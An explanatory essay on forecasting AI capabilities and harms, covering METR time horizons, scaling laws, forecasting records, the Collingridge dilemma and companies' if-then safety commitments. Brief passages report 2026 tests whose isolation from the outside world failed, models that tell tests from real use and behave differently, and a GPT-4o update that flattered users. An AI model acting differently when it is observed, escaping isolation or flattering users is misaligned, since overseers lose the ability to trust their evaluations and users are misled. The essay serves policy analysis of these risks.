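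*We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, an online essay written after ChatGPT's release, shows how hard it is to judge who foresaw a development in AI. Its author regretted not having foreseen that companies would connect early general-purpose systems to the internet for profit, which could make boxing (isolating an AI from the outside world) irrelevant. He thought he could have foreseen this with a little more effort, but wondered whether that was hindsight bias. In reply, the researcher Kaj Sotala pointed to publications from 2015 and 2018 that discussed the financial incentives to deploy ever more capable systems. One reader owned the book containing the 2018 text, but complained that the warning was in chapter 22 and that he had never seen it.

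Even the essay's revised expectation was only partly right. Companies did connect their systems to the internet, but boxing still mattered, because the tests of 2026 were supposed to be isolated from the outside world and the isolation failed. Developers had heeded the general warning but overestimated how well the isolation worked.

### What fiction anticipated

Fiction also anticipated many present harms. *Current AI harms are also sci-fi*, another online essay, collects examples to answer people who dismiss future AI dangers as science fiction. In Damon Knight's story "Thing of Beauty" (1958), a man enters a machine's drawing in an art competition as his nephew's work, and it wins. In 2022 an image made with the AI program Midjourney won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, and the judges did not realise how it had been made. In "All the Troubles of the World", also from 1958, a computer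 predicts crimes, and the authorities arrest a man for a murder that has not taken place.

These stories show that a danger isn't impossible just because it appeared in fiction, and that people can imagine a machine's social effects long before anyone knows how to build it. That makes them useful to an analyst listing scenarios, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely each scenario is. One reader of the essay replied that science fiction is also full of teleportation, antigravity and faster-than-light spacecraft. If stories had described 1,000 inventions and 50 of them now existed, that would suggest an invention in a story had a 5% chance of becoming real. Someone who collected only the successes would see 50 correct predictions out of 50. The stories also give no dates, and a vague enough plot will eventually match some real event.

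The same problem affects the warnings from Weizenbaum, Deeptrace and Sotala. They are easy to find today because the harms occurred and people went back to look for someone who had predicted them. Without a count of equally specific warnings that proved wrong, a company can learn little from these successes about which of today's warnings to act on.

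## Why the growth of AI capability is hard to extrapolate

Many harms from generative AI become possible only when systems reach a certain level of capability, so analysts have to estimate when that will happen. The obvious method is to extrapolate from a past trend, but people have poor intuition for exponential growth, and even correct calculations give very different answers depending on the trend chosen.

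### Exponential growth bias

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, which stood for a quantity like pollution over five years. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the series reaches about 22,000 after another five years. Ninety per cent of the participants guessed less than half of that, and two thirds guessed less than a tenth. The tendency to underestimate this kind of growth is called exponential growth bias.

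Participants seemed to know that they should keep multiplying, but they multiplied by too little. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) reports that if the true yearly factor is eᵇ, most people behaved as if it were about e^(0.2b) when they saw numbers and e^(0.04b) when they saw a graph. In the series above, where b is 1, a person who used those factors would continue from 148 to only about 400 after seeing the numbers, or about 180 after seeing a graph. Some people guessed higher, mainly because they were more willing to name large numbers.

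People can extrapolate exponential growth less accurately when they have more data. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 students three, five or seven points from the same curves. Students who saw three points gave estimates about three times as high as those who saw seven, perhaps because closely spaced points differ less from one another. Someone who follows every new AI model might therefore underestimate progress more than someone who compares models a year apart, though this is a guess.

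*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that people still badly underestimated exponential growth even while living through it during the coronavirus pandemic, especially on graphs with an ordinary linear scale. Their predictions were close to correct on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount. An experiment in *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) showed that people also do much better when they are given a doubling time instead of a growth rate. AI researchers now often report progress in doubling times and plot it on logarithmic scales, so a careful reader can avoid much of this bias.

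### Three doubling times

The best-known doubling times come from the organisation METR and describe the growth of AI systems' time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, measured it with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The easiest took a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a script. One of the hardest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took eight hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, had each AI system attempt every task about eight times, and fitted a curve to the results:

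P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the system's time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. By this measure, GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes in 2025.

A system with a two-hour horizon at 50% success can have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of METR's tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than those at 50%. The success rate that matters depends on the harm, since an attacker who can try again needs only occasional success, while a hospital that relies on an AI agent needs it to succeed far more than 80% of the time.

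Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019. METR (2026) used a larger set of 228 tasks and estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. If growth continued at these rates for two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 12 hours at the first rate, 48 hours at the second and 295 hours at the third.

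| Doubling time | Models used in the fit | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Released from 2019 to early 2025 | about 12 hours |
| 131 days | Released since 2023 | about 48 hours |
| 89 days | Released since 2024 | about 295 hours |

Twelve hours is a day and a half of work, and 295 hours is more than seven weeks. All three forecasts apply the correct formula to published measurements.

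The choice of starting year accounts for much more of this difference than statistical error does. The 95% interval around the 207-day estimate runs from 166 to 240 days, which would give between 8 and 21 hours after two years. Starting earlier brings in more models but averages over periods when growth rates may have differed. A later start reflects recent growth better, but it leaves few models, so a temporary spurt could be mistaken for a lasting change.

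The estimated growth rate also depends on the tasks used to measure it. For models released since 2023, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days with its old task set and 131 days with its new one. The new tasks made the trend steeper by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate benchmark built from real software repairs, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days.

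METR treats the human working times as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in them. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

In a long forecast, a small error in the doubling time matters more than a large error in the starting horizon. At a doubling time of 89 days, a starting horizon that is wrong by a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast date by about three and a half months, regardless of the forecast's length. But a doubling time 10% longer or shorter changes the two-year forecast from 295 hours to 176 or 554, and the gap widens with each additional year.

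Later measurements offer a rough test of the three rates. In METR's larger task set, o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes at its release in April 2025. From that starting point, the three rates imply horizons of about 7, 14 and 35 hours a year later. In spring 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The 207-day rate was clearly too slow for that year, but METR's tasks were no longer hard enough to distinguish between the other two rates.

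### The top of the task set

A system's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which its success rate falls to 50%. To find it, METR needs tasks that the system often fails. By January 2026, few tasks were left that the newest models could not complete. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those, with estimates for the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

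When a model solves nearly every task, the fitted curve of success rate against task length crosses 50% at a length beyond almost all of the tasks, so a few results on the longest ones can change the estimate greatly. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which meant the method stopped giving reliable results just as systems became capable of work that takes a person days.

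Even when horizons are measured reliably, the same proportional increase can be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models moved through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so the choice of tasks may explain part of the fast growth in those years. However, growth continued afterwards, with the leading horizon in METR's data rising from about one hour in February 2025 to more than five hours in November.

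METR published an update in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. In one new task, models had to design evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check, but it is harder to train judgement this way, such as how to choose a research question. A trend in checkable tasks may therefore not carry over to tasks that require judgement.

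Two other analyses from that month disagree about whether progress is slower or faster than the trend. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies.

METR spent 11 weeks studying AI development at Anthropic and found that benchmark scores there had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The two findings can both be true, because one concerns the length of everyday tasks at OpenAI and the other test scores at Anthropic. An analyst who wants a single growth rate for "AI capability" would have to choose between them.

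### Exponentials and S-curves

No real quantity grows exponentially forever. Many technologies follow an S-curve instead, with growth that speeds up at first and then levels off at a ceiling. The usual formula is

h(t) = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where L is the ceiling, k sets the speed, and t₀ is the inflection point, at which growth begins to slow. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so h(t) is close to L × e^(k(t − t₀)). This is an ordinary exponential. The table compares an exponential with two S-curves that also start at one hour and initially grow at nearly the same rate.

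| Time elapsed, in doublings of the exponential | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 hours | 7.9 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 5 | 32 hours | 31 hours | 24 hours |
| 10 | 1,024 hours | 506 hours | 91 hours |

After three doublings, the curves differ by less than 10%. METR's estimates for single models can be off by a factor of two, so they are too imprecise to distinguish the curves at that stage. METR argues against fitting an S-curve for a similar reason. It sees no sign of a slowdown, and without one, small changes in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

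In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve that matched METR's time-horizon data up to November 2025 more closely than an exponential did. The curve's inflection point was in June 2025. They did not offer it as a forecast and said that the data alone could not rule out either shape. As a forecast, it would have failed quickly. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, and the best time horizons around June 2025 were roughly two hours, so the ceiling would have been about four hours. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the data they used, at almost five hours.

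Their more general suggestion, that AI capability is the product of several technologies, each with its own S-curve, is harder to dismiss. Larger models and more data drove progress first, and from late 2024 developers also trained models to reason step by step before answering. On this view, capability keeps growing rapidly only while new technologies take off as older ones level off. Extrapolating the exponential therefore assumes that developers will keep finding new methods in time. They have done so for over a decade, but graphs of past performance do not show whether the next method exists.

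### What scaling laws predict

Developers can forecast one quantity very well. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its loss is its average prediction error, calculated from the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that loss falls smoothly as models receive more computing power, roughly as

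loss ∝ C^(−0.05),

where C is the amount of computing used in training. Ten times as much computing lowers the loss by about 11%, and 1,000 times as much lowers it by about 29%. Such regularities are called scaling laws. Before it finished training GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss accurately from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing.

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it is a poor measure of any particular ability. A model could become much better at arithmetic or at writing malicious code with hardly any change in its loss, because such text makes up a small share of the total. For example, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes a test in which a model had to judge whether a bet had been wise given the odds, regardless of whether it had paid off. Larger models had been doing worse on this test than smaller ones, but GPT-4 answered nearly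 every question correctly.

Scaling laws also hold only for a given training method. The scaling laws published in 2020 described models trained to predict text and did not cover the later training in step-by-step reasoning.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued that this combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities makes harm hard to anticipate. One of their examples was three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got less than 1% of the sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%.

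Later that year Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such cases and called them emergent abilities. They counted an ability as emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. Typically, models below a certain size did no better than chance, and models above it did much better. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept across the sciences, notes that Wei and colleagues borrowed the idea from the physicist Philip Anderson, who had argued that changes in quantity can produce changes in kind. If dangerous abilities appeared in this way, tests on smaller models would give no warning.

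Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that sudden jumps in AI capability might come from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each step right is p and the steps are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p¹⁰. As p rises from 80% to 90% and then 99%, the score rises from 11% to 35% and then 90%, so a gradual improvement in skill can look like a sudden jump. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit, many of the jumps disappeared.

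Researchers still disagree about how to interpret apparent jumps in ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness as contested, because accuracy jumps sharply while the underlying error changes smoothly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) counts an ability as emergent only if extending a scaling law from smaller models would not have predicted it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports another explanation, that larger models simply become better at using examples and following instructions. It also notes that some researchers call any ability emergent if nobody trained the model for it, a definition that has little to do with sudden change.

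Schaeffer's argument helps an analyst who already knows which ability to watch. In a hypothetical 20-step cyberattack, a model that has a 90% chance of completing each step completes the whole attack 12% of the time. If the rate per step is rising steadily and will soon reach 97%, the analyst can predict that the attack will then succeed 54% of the time. A test that recorded only complete attacks would have made this increase look like a sudden jump.

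The argument doesn't help with an ability that nobody has thought to measure, and lists of harms have the same gap. Harm can also depend on whether the complete result works. Malicious software that is 90% correct may do nothing, so the damage can start suddenly even when the underlying skill grew smoothly.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Some of the clearest evidence on AI forecasting comes from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. In August 2021, the best system solved 6.9% of them. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had experienced forecasters predict the best score in June 2022. They expected about 13%, but Google's Minerva model reached 50.3%. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, but overestimated progress on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately altered pictures.

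From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

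| Outcome by 2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four outcomes were not independent. The same improvements in language models lay behind all of them, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

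Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate but still did not beat the trend formula. The formulas had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Even so, these results are a good reason to start from a trend, despite the difficulty of choosing one. Accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to participants' estimates of long-term risks such as human extinction.

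The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If they do, the median expert expects this to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To meet the definition, AI would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also warned in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

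Close observers of AI have also underestimated its progress. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic's acceleration surprised many readers, including members of METR's team. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

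### Forecasts that were too fast

Forecasters can also overestimate progress, as car companies did with driverless cars. In 2016 Ford announced that it would have a fully driverless car in commercial service by 2021. It never did, and its self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Tesla's first robotaxi service opened in 2025 with a small number of cars. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had offered driverless rides to the public in Phoenix since 2020, so the technology existed, but it spread far more slowly than the companies had promised.

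The tournament's participants were also too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, but the median superforecaster expected 320,000 tonnes and the median expert expected 600,000.

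A detailed forecast of AI progress can be too fast on one measure and too slow on another. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. When they graded its predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a rate at which a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. Naam's figures from OpenAI also show real work well behind the scenario. Mowshowitz, however, interprets METR's study of Anthropic as showing that events are several months ahead of it.

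Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have moved their predictions for the first "weakly general" AI system both earlier and later. Their median date moved earlier by many years during 2022. In early 2024 they expected such a system around 2026, but by July 2026 the median was August 2028. The date may have moved later for reasons other than slower progress, because the question requires a single system to pass several specific tests, including an old video game, and developers have little reason to build one that does. The question has no outcome yet, so nobody can say which of the dates was wrong.

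### Whether the errors have a direction

Since 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests with answers that a computer can check. They have more often overestimated how soon a technology would work reliably and cheaply enough for wide use. This record supports moving forecast dates earlier for progress on such tests, but not for wide use.

A plausible reason for the difference is that a benchmark score can jump when one company trains a better model, while a driverless taxi service also needs vehicles, permits and insurance. It must also have a very low rate of serious accidents, which takes hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate. The slowest of these limits the service's progress.

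The evidence for this pattern is thin. The test of altered pictures was a benchmark, yet forecasters overestimated progress on it. It is also hard to tell whether the pattern comes from the kind of question or the kind of forecaster. Many of the predictions about driverless cars came from companies that wanted customers and investors, while the tournament rewarded its participants for accuracy. The climate questions offer a little evidence that the kind of question matters, because the same people who underestimated AI also overestimated hydrogen and carbon capture.

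Because of this distinction, risk analysts need different forecasts for different harms. A harm that requires many organisations to adopt AI, such as widespread errors in medical care, may arrive later than test scores suggest. A single attacker with access to a new model does not have to wait for adoption, permits or insurance, so benchmark scores, which have risen unexpectedly fast, are a better guide to when an attack becomes possible.

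## Evidence that arrives late and decisions that cannot wait

Even a good forecast of a new system's capabilities does not establish how much harm the system will do once people use it. Researchers may need most of a year to find out, and by then the developer has often replaced the system.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The general problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University and described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. Once the effects are clear, so many businesses and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

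Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve this problem. He advised choosing options whose mistakes are quick to find and easy and inexpensive to fix. In later work he recommended developing technology in small steps, at roughly the pace at which people can learn from it, and avoiding designs that have to be right the first time.

Generative AI is already hard to change in some respects. Klenk points out that it has spread through workplaces faster than personal computers or the internet did, and that companies are building it into search engines and other everyday tools before its long-term effects are clear. Users also become attached to particular versions. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored GPT-4o within days.

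How easily a developer can correct a mistake depends on how it released the model. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users because the model ran on the company's own servers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and that its safeguards are easier to remove. It also notes that open models help researchers. Outsiders may therefore find a fault in an open model sooner, but the developer can do less about it.

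Critics have questioned both halves of the dilemma. The effects of a new technology are sometimes known early. Doctors warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, but Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, did not stop until 2021. The delay had more to do with who had the power to act than with missing information. The eventual ban also shows that late change is possible, although many people had breathed the lead by then.

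Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek (2019) raised a different objection, using online comments about Google Glass, glasses that could film other people. They found that commenters were already rethinking what privacy meant before most of them had seen the product. If a technology changes the values by which people judge it, waiting to see its effects does not let them judge it neutrally. Collingridge's remedy has its own difficulty, because judging whether a decision will be easy to reverse also requires some foresight. Few people, for example, would have guessed that users would object to losing an old chatbot.

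### A trial of last year's models

Some questions take a long time to answer, such as whether AI could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Language models do well on written biology tests, but laboratory work also requires manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether the models help beginners in a real laboratory.

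Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. The 76 people in the first group could use the internet but no AI. The 77 in the second could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks from 26 June 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

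The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a type of virus not known to cause disease. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This is weak evidence that AI made no difference. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

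Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. After seeing the low success rates, the researchers decided to pool all five tasks in one analysis. They estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. But participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and those with AI found it less helpful in the eighth week than in the second.

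The results apply to the models of summer 2025, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 was available for about the last two weeks of the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five days. Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the final session. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, and time horizons on software tasks would have quadrupled since that session at METR's fastest estimate of a doubling every 89 days. The trial did not test Opus 4.6 or later models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced systems. They add that beginners may get better at using AI even if the models stay the same.

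A larger trial would narrow the intervals but would probably take longer. Publishing preliminary results, for example, could avoid some of the delay, but cells still take days to grow.

### A benchmark overtaken in six months

Automated tests are much faster, but their results can also go out of date quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI system, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

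An analyst who concluded in March that AI agents could not cope with unfamiliar environments would have had good evidence, but the conclusion would have been badly out of date by autumn. If a laboratory trial had begun in March and taken as long as the biology trial, nearly eight months from first session to publication, its results would have appeared around November and described agents from the time of the 0.50% result.

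The comparison is valid only if the test conditions match. The 62.7% score comes from the benchmark's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls, among other things, what the model can remember between moves. This harness is the same for every company's models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. Astra scored 96.7% with those features on and its reasoning setting off.

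Earlier that summer, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar effect in GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the mistake and acknowledged that the site had made it too. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large increase.

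It is less clear what this progress means for risk. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real-world situations.

### The evidence dilemma and the evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act too early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The same delay affects their report, which appeared in February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025, so it predates ARC-AGI-3.

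The evidence dilemma adds to Collingridge's the problem that rules, as well as technologies, can become hard to change. Companies build compliance departments around the rules, and officials are reluctant to repeal a safety measure that might turn out to have been necessary.

An invented example shows how the choice between acting now and waiting for evidence depends on which mistakes can be undone. A safeguard against a suspected danger costs $10 million a year. If the danger is real, going without the safeguard costs $100 million a year. A one-year study will settle whether it is real. Waiting for the study costs, on average, $100 million times the probability that the danger is real, so acting now is cheaper if that probability is above 10%.

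Suppose instead that the harm, once it starts, cannot be stopped for ten years. The expected cost of waiting is then p × $1 billion, and acting is cheaper if p is above about 1%. But if the safeguard is a law that nobody can repeal for ten years, it costs $100 million in total, and the threshold goes back to 10%. A temporary safeguard against a lasting harm can therefore be worthwhile on much weaker evidence than a permanent one. The example assumes that the safeguard works and that someone can estimate p, which is often the most disputed part.

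Better tests would help, but test results do not measure harm. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a system performs in tests before release and how useful or dangerous it is in practice. Test scores often overstate practical usefulness. In the biology trial, for example, models that outperformed experts on written tests gave beginners little measurable help.

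Tests can also understate what a model can do. Astra scored about 37 points lower on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness than with OpenAI's memory features, and an attacker can use whichever setup works best. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each. An analyst who knows that test results differ from real use still can't correct a score without knowing the direction of the difference.

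### If-then commitments

To avoid acting too early, some AI companies have made if-then commitments, which are promises to introduce particular safeguards if a model reaches a stated capability. Nobody needs to forecast when that will happen, and the company pays for the safeguards only once they are needed.

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on this idea in September 2023. If a model could give substantial help with making biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to protect it better against theft and misuse. The policy grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It defined the lower levels in detail but left those for much more capable models largely undefined. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues.

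The commitments work only if someone can tell whether a model has reached the threshold. When it announced the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) conceded that this had proved much harder than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a long laboratory trial to resolve this, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models come out before such studies end.

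The same thing happened with a threshold for automating AI research. In February, Anthropic (2026) stated in the policy's public log that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than the company would like.

An unclear threshold also creates a conflict of interest. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that declaring a threshold crossed would have forced Anthropic to adopt expensive safeguards or even stop work, so the company had a reason not to declare it. This can matter even if the staff are honest, because a small preference for one answer can decide the result when the evidence is balanced.

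### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, contained the strictest if-then commitment. It implicitly required the company to pause training temporarily if its models improved faster than its safety procedures. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that requirement.

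Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one company does little good if the others continue, because the risk depends on all developers and a company that falls behind may lose influence over the others. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish regular risk reports, but now presents some of the stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry.

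The old pledge had been weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund found that a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to pass the same threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought the company had committed to pausing, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

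Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. But they warn that reporting a high risk and then justifying a release probably won't attract the public attention that breaking an explicit pledge would have. Other companies may also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

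Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic did pause general releases of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks, to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as a proactive step and said that no particular safety problem had caused it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on how companies build it, and rejects the idea that it carries a fixed probability of disaster. On that view, a delay is useful if the company spends it improving its safeguards, and Anthropic moved technical staff to safety work for the six weeks.

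Anthropic paused voluntarily, without a binding pledge, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. This counts against the view that only a binding rule could produce a pause. But Anthropic chose the timing and length, and can resume when it likes. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* accepts that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for the more powerful systems the company is trying to build.

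### Acting because a danger cannot be ruled out

OpenAI dealt with an unclear threshold differently. Under its rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level of cyber capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level.

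Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's actions during training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place. The new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

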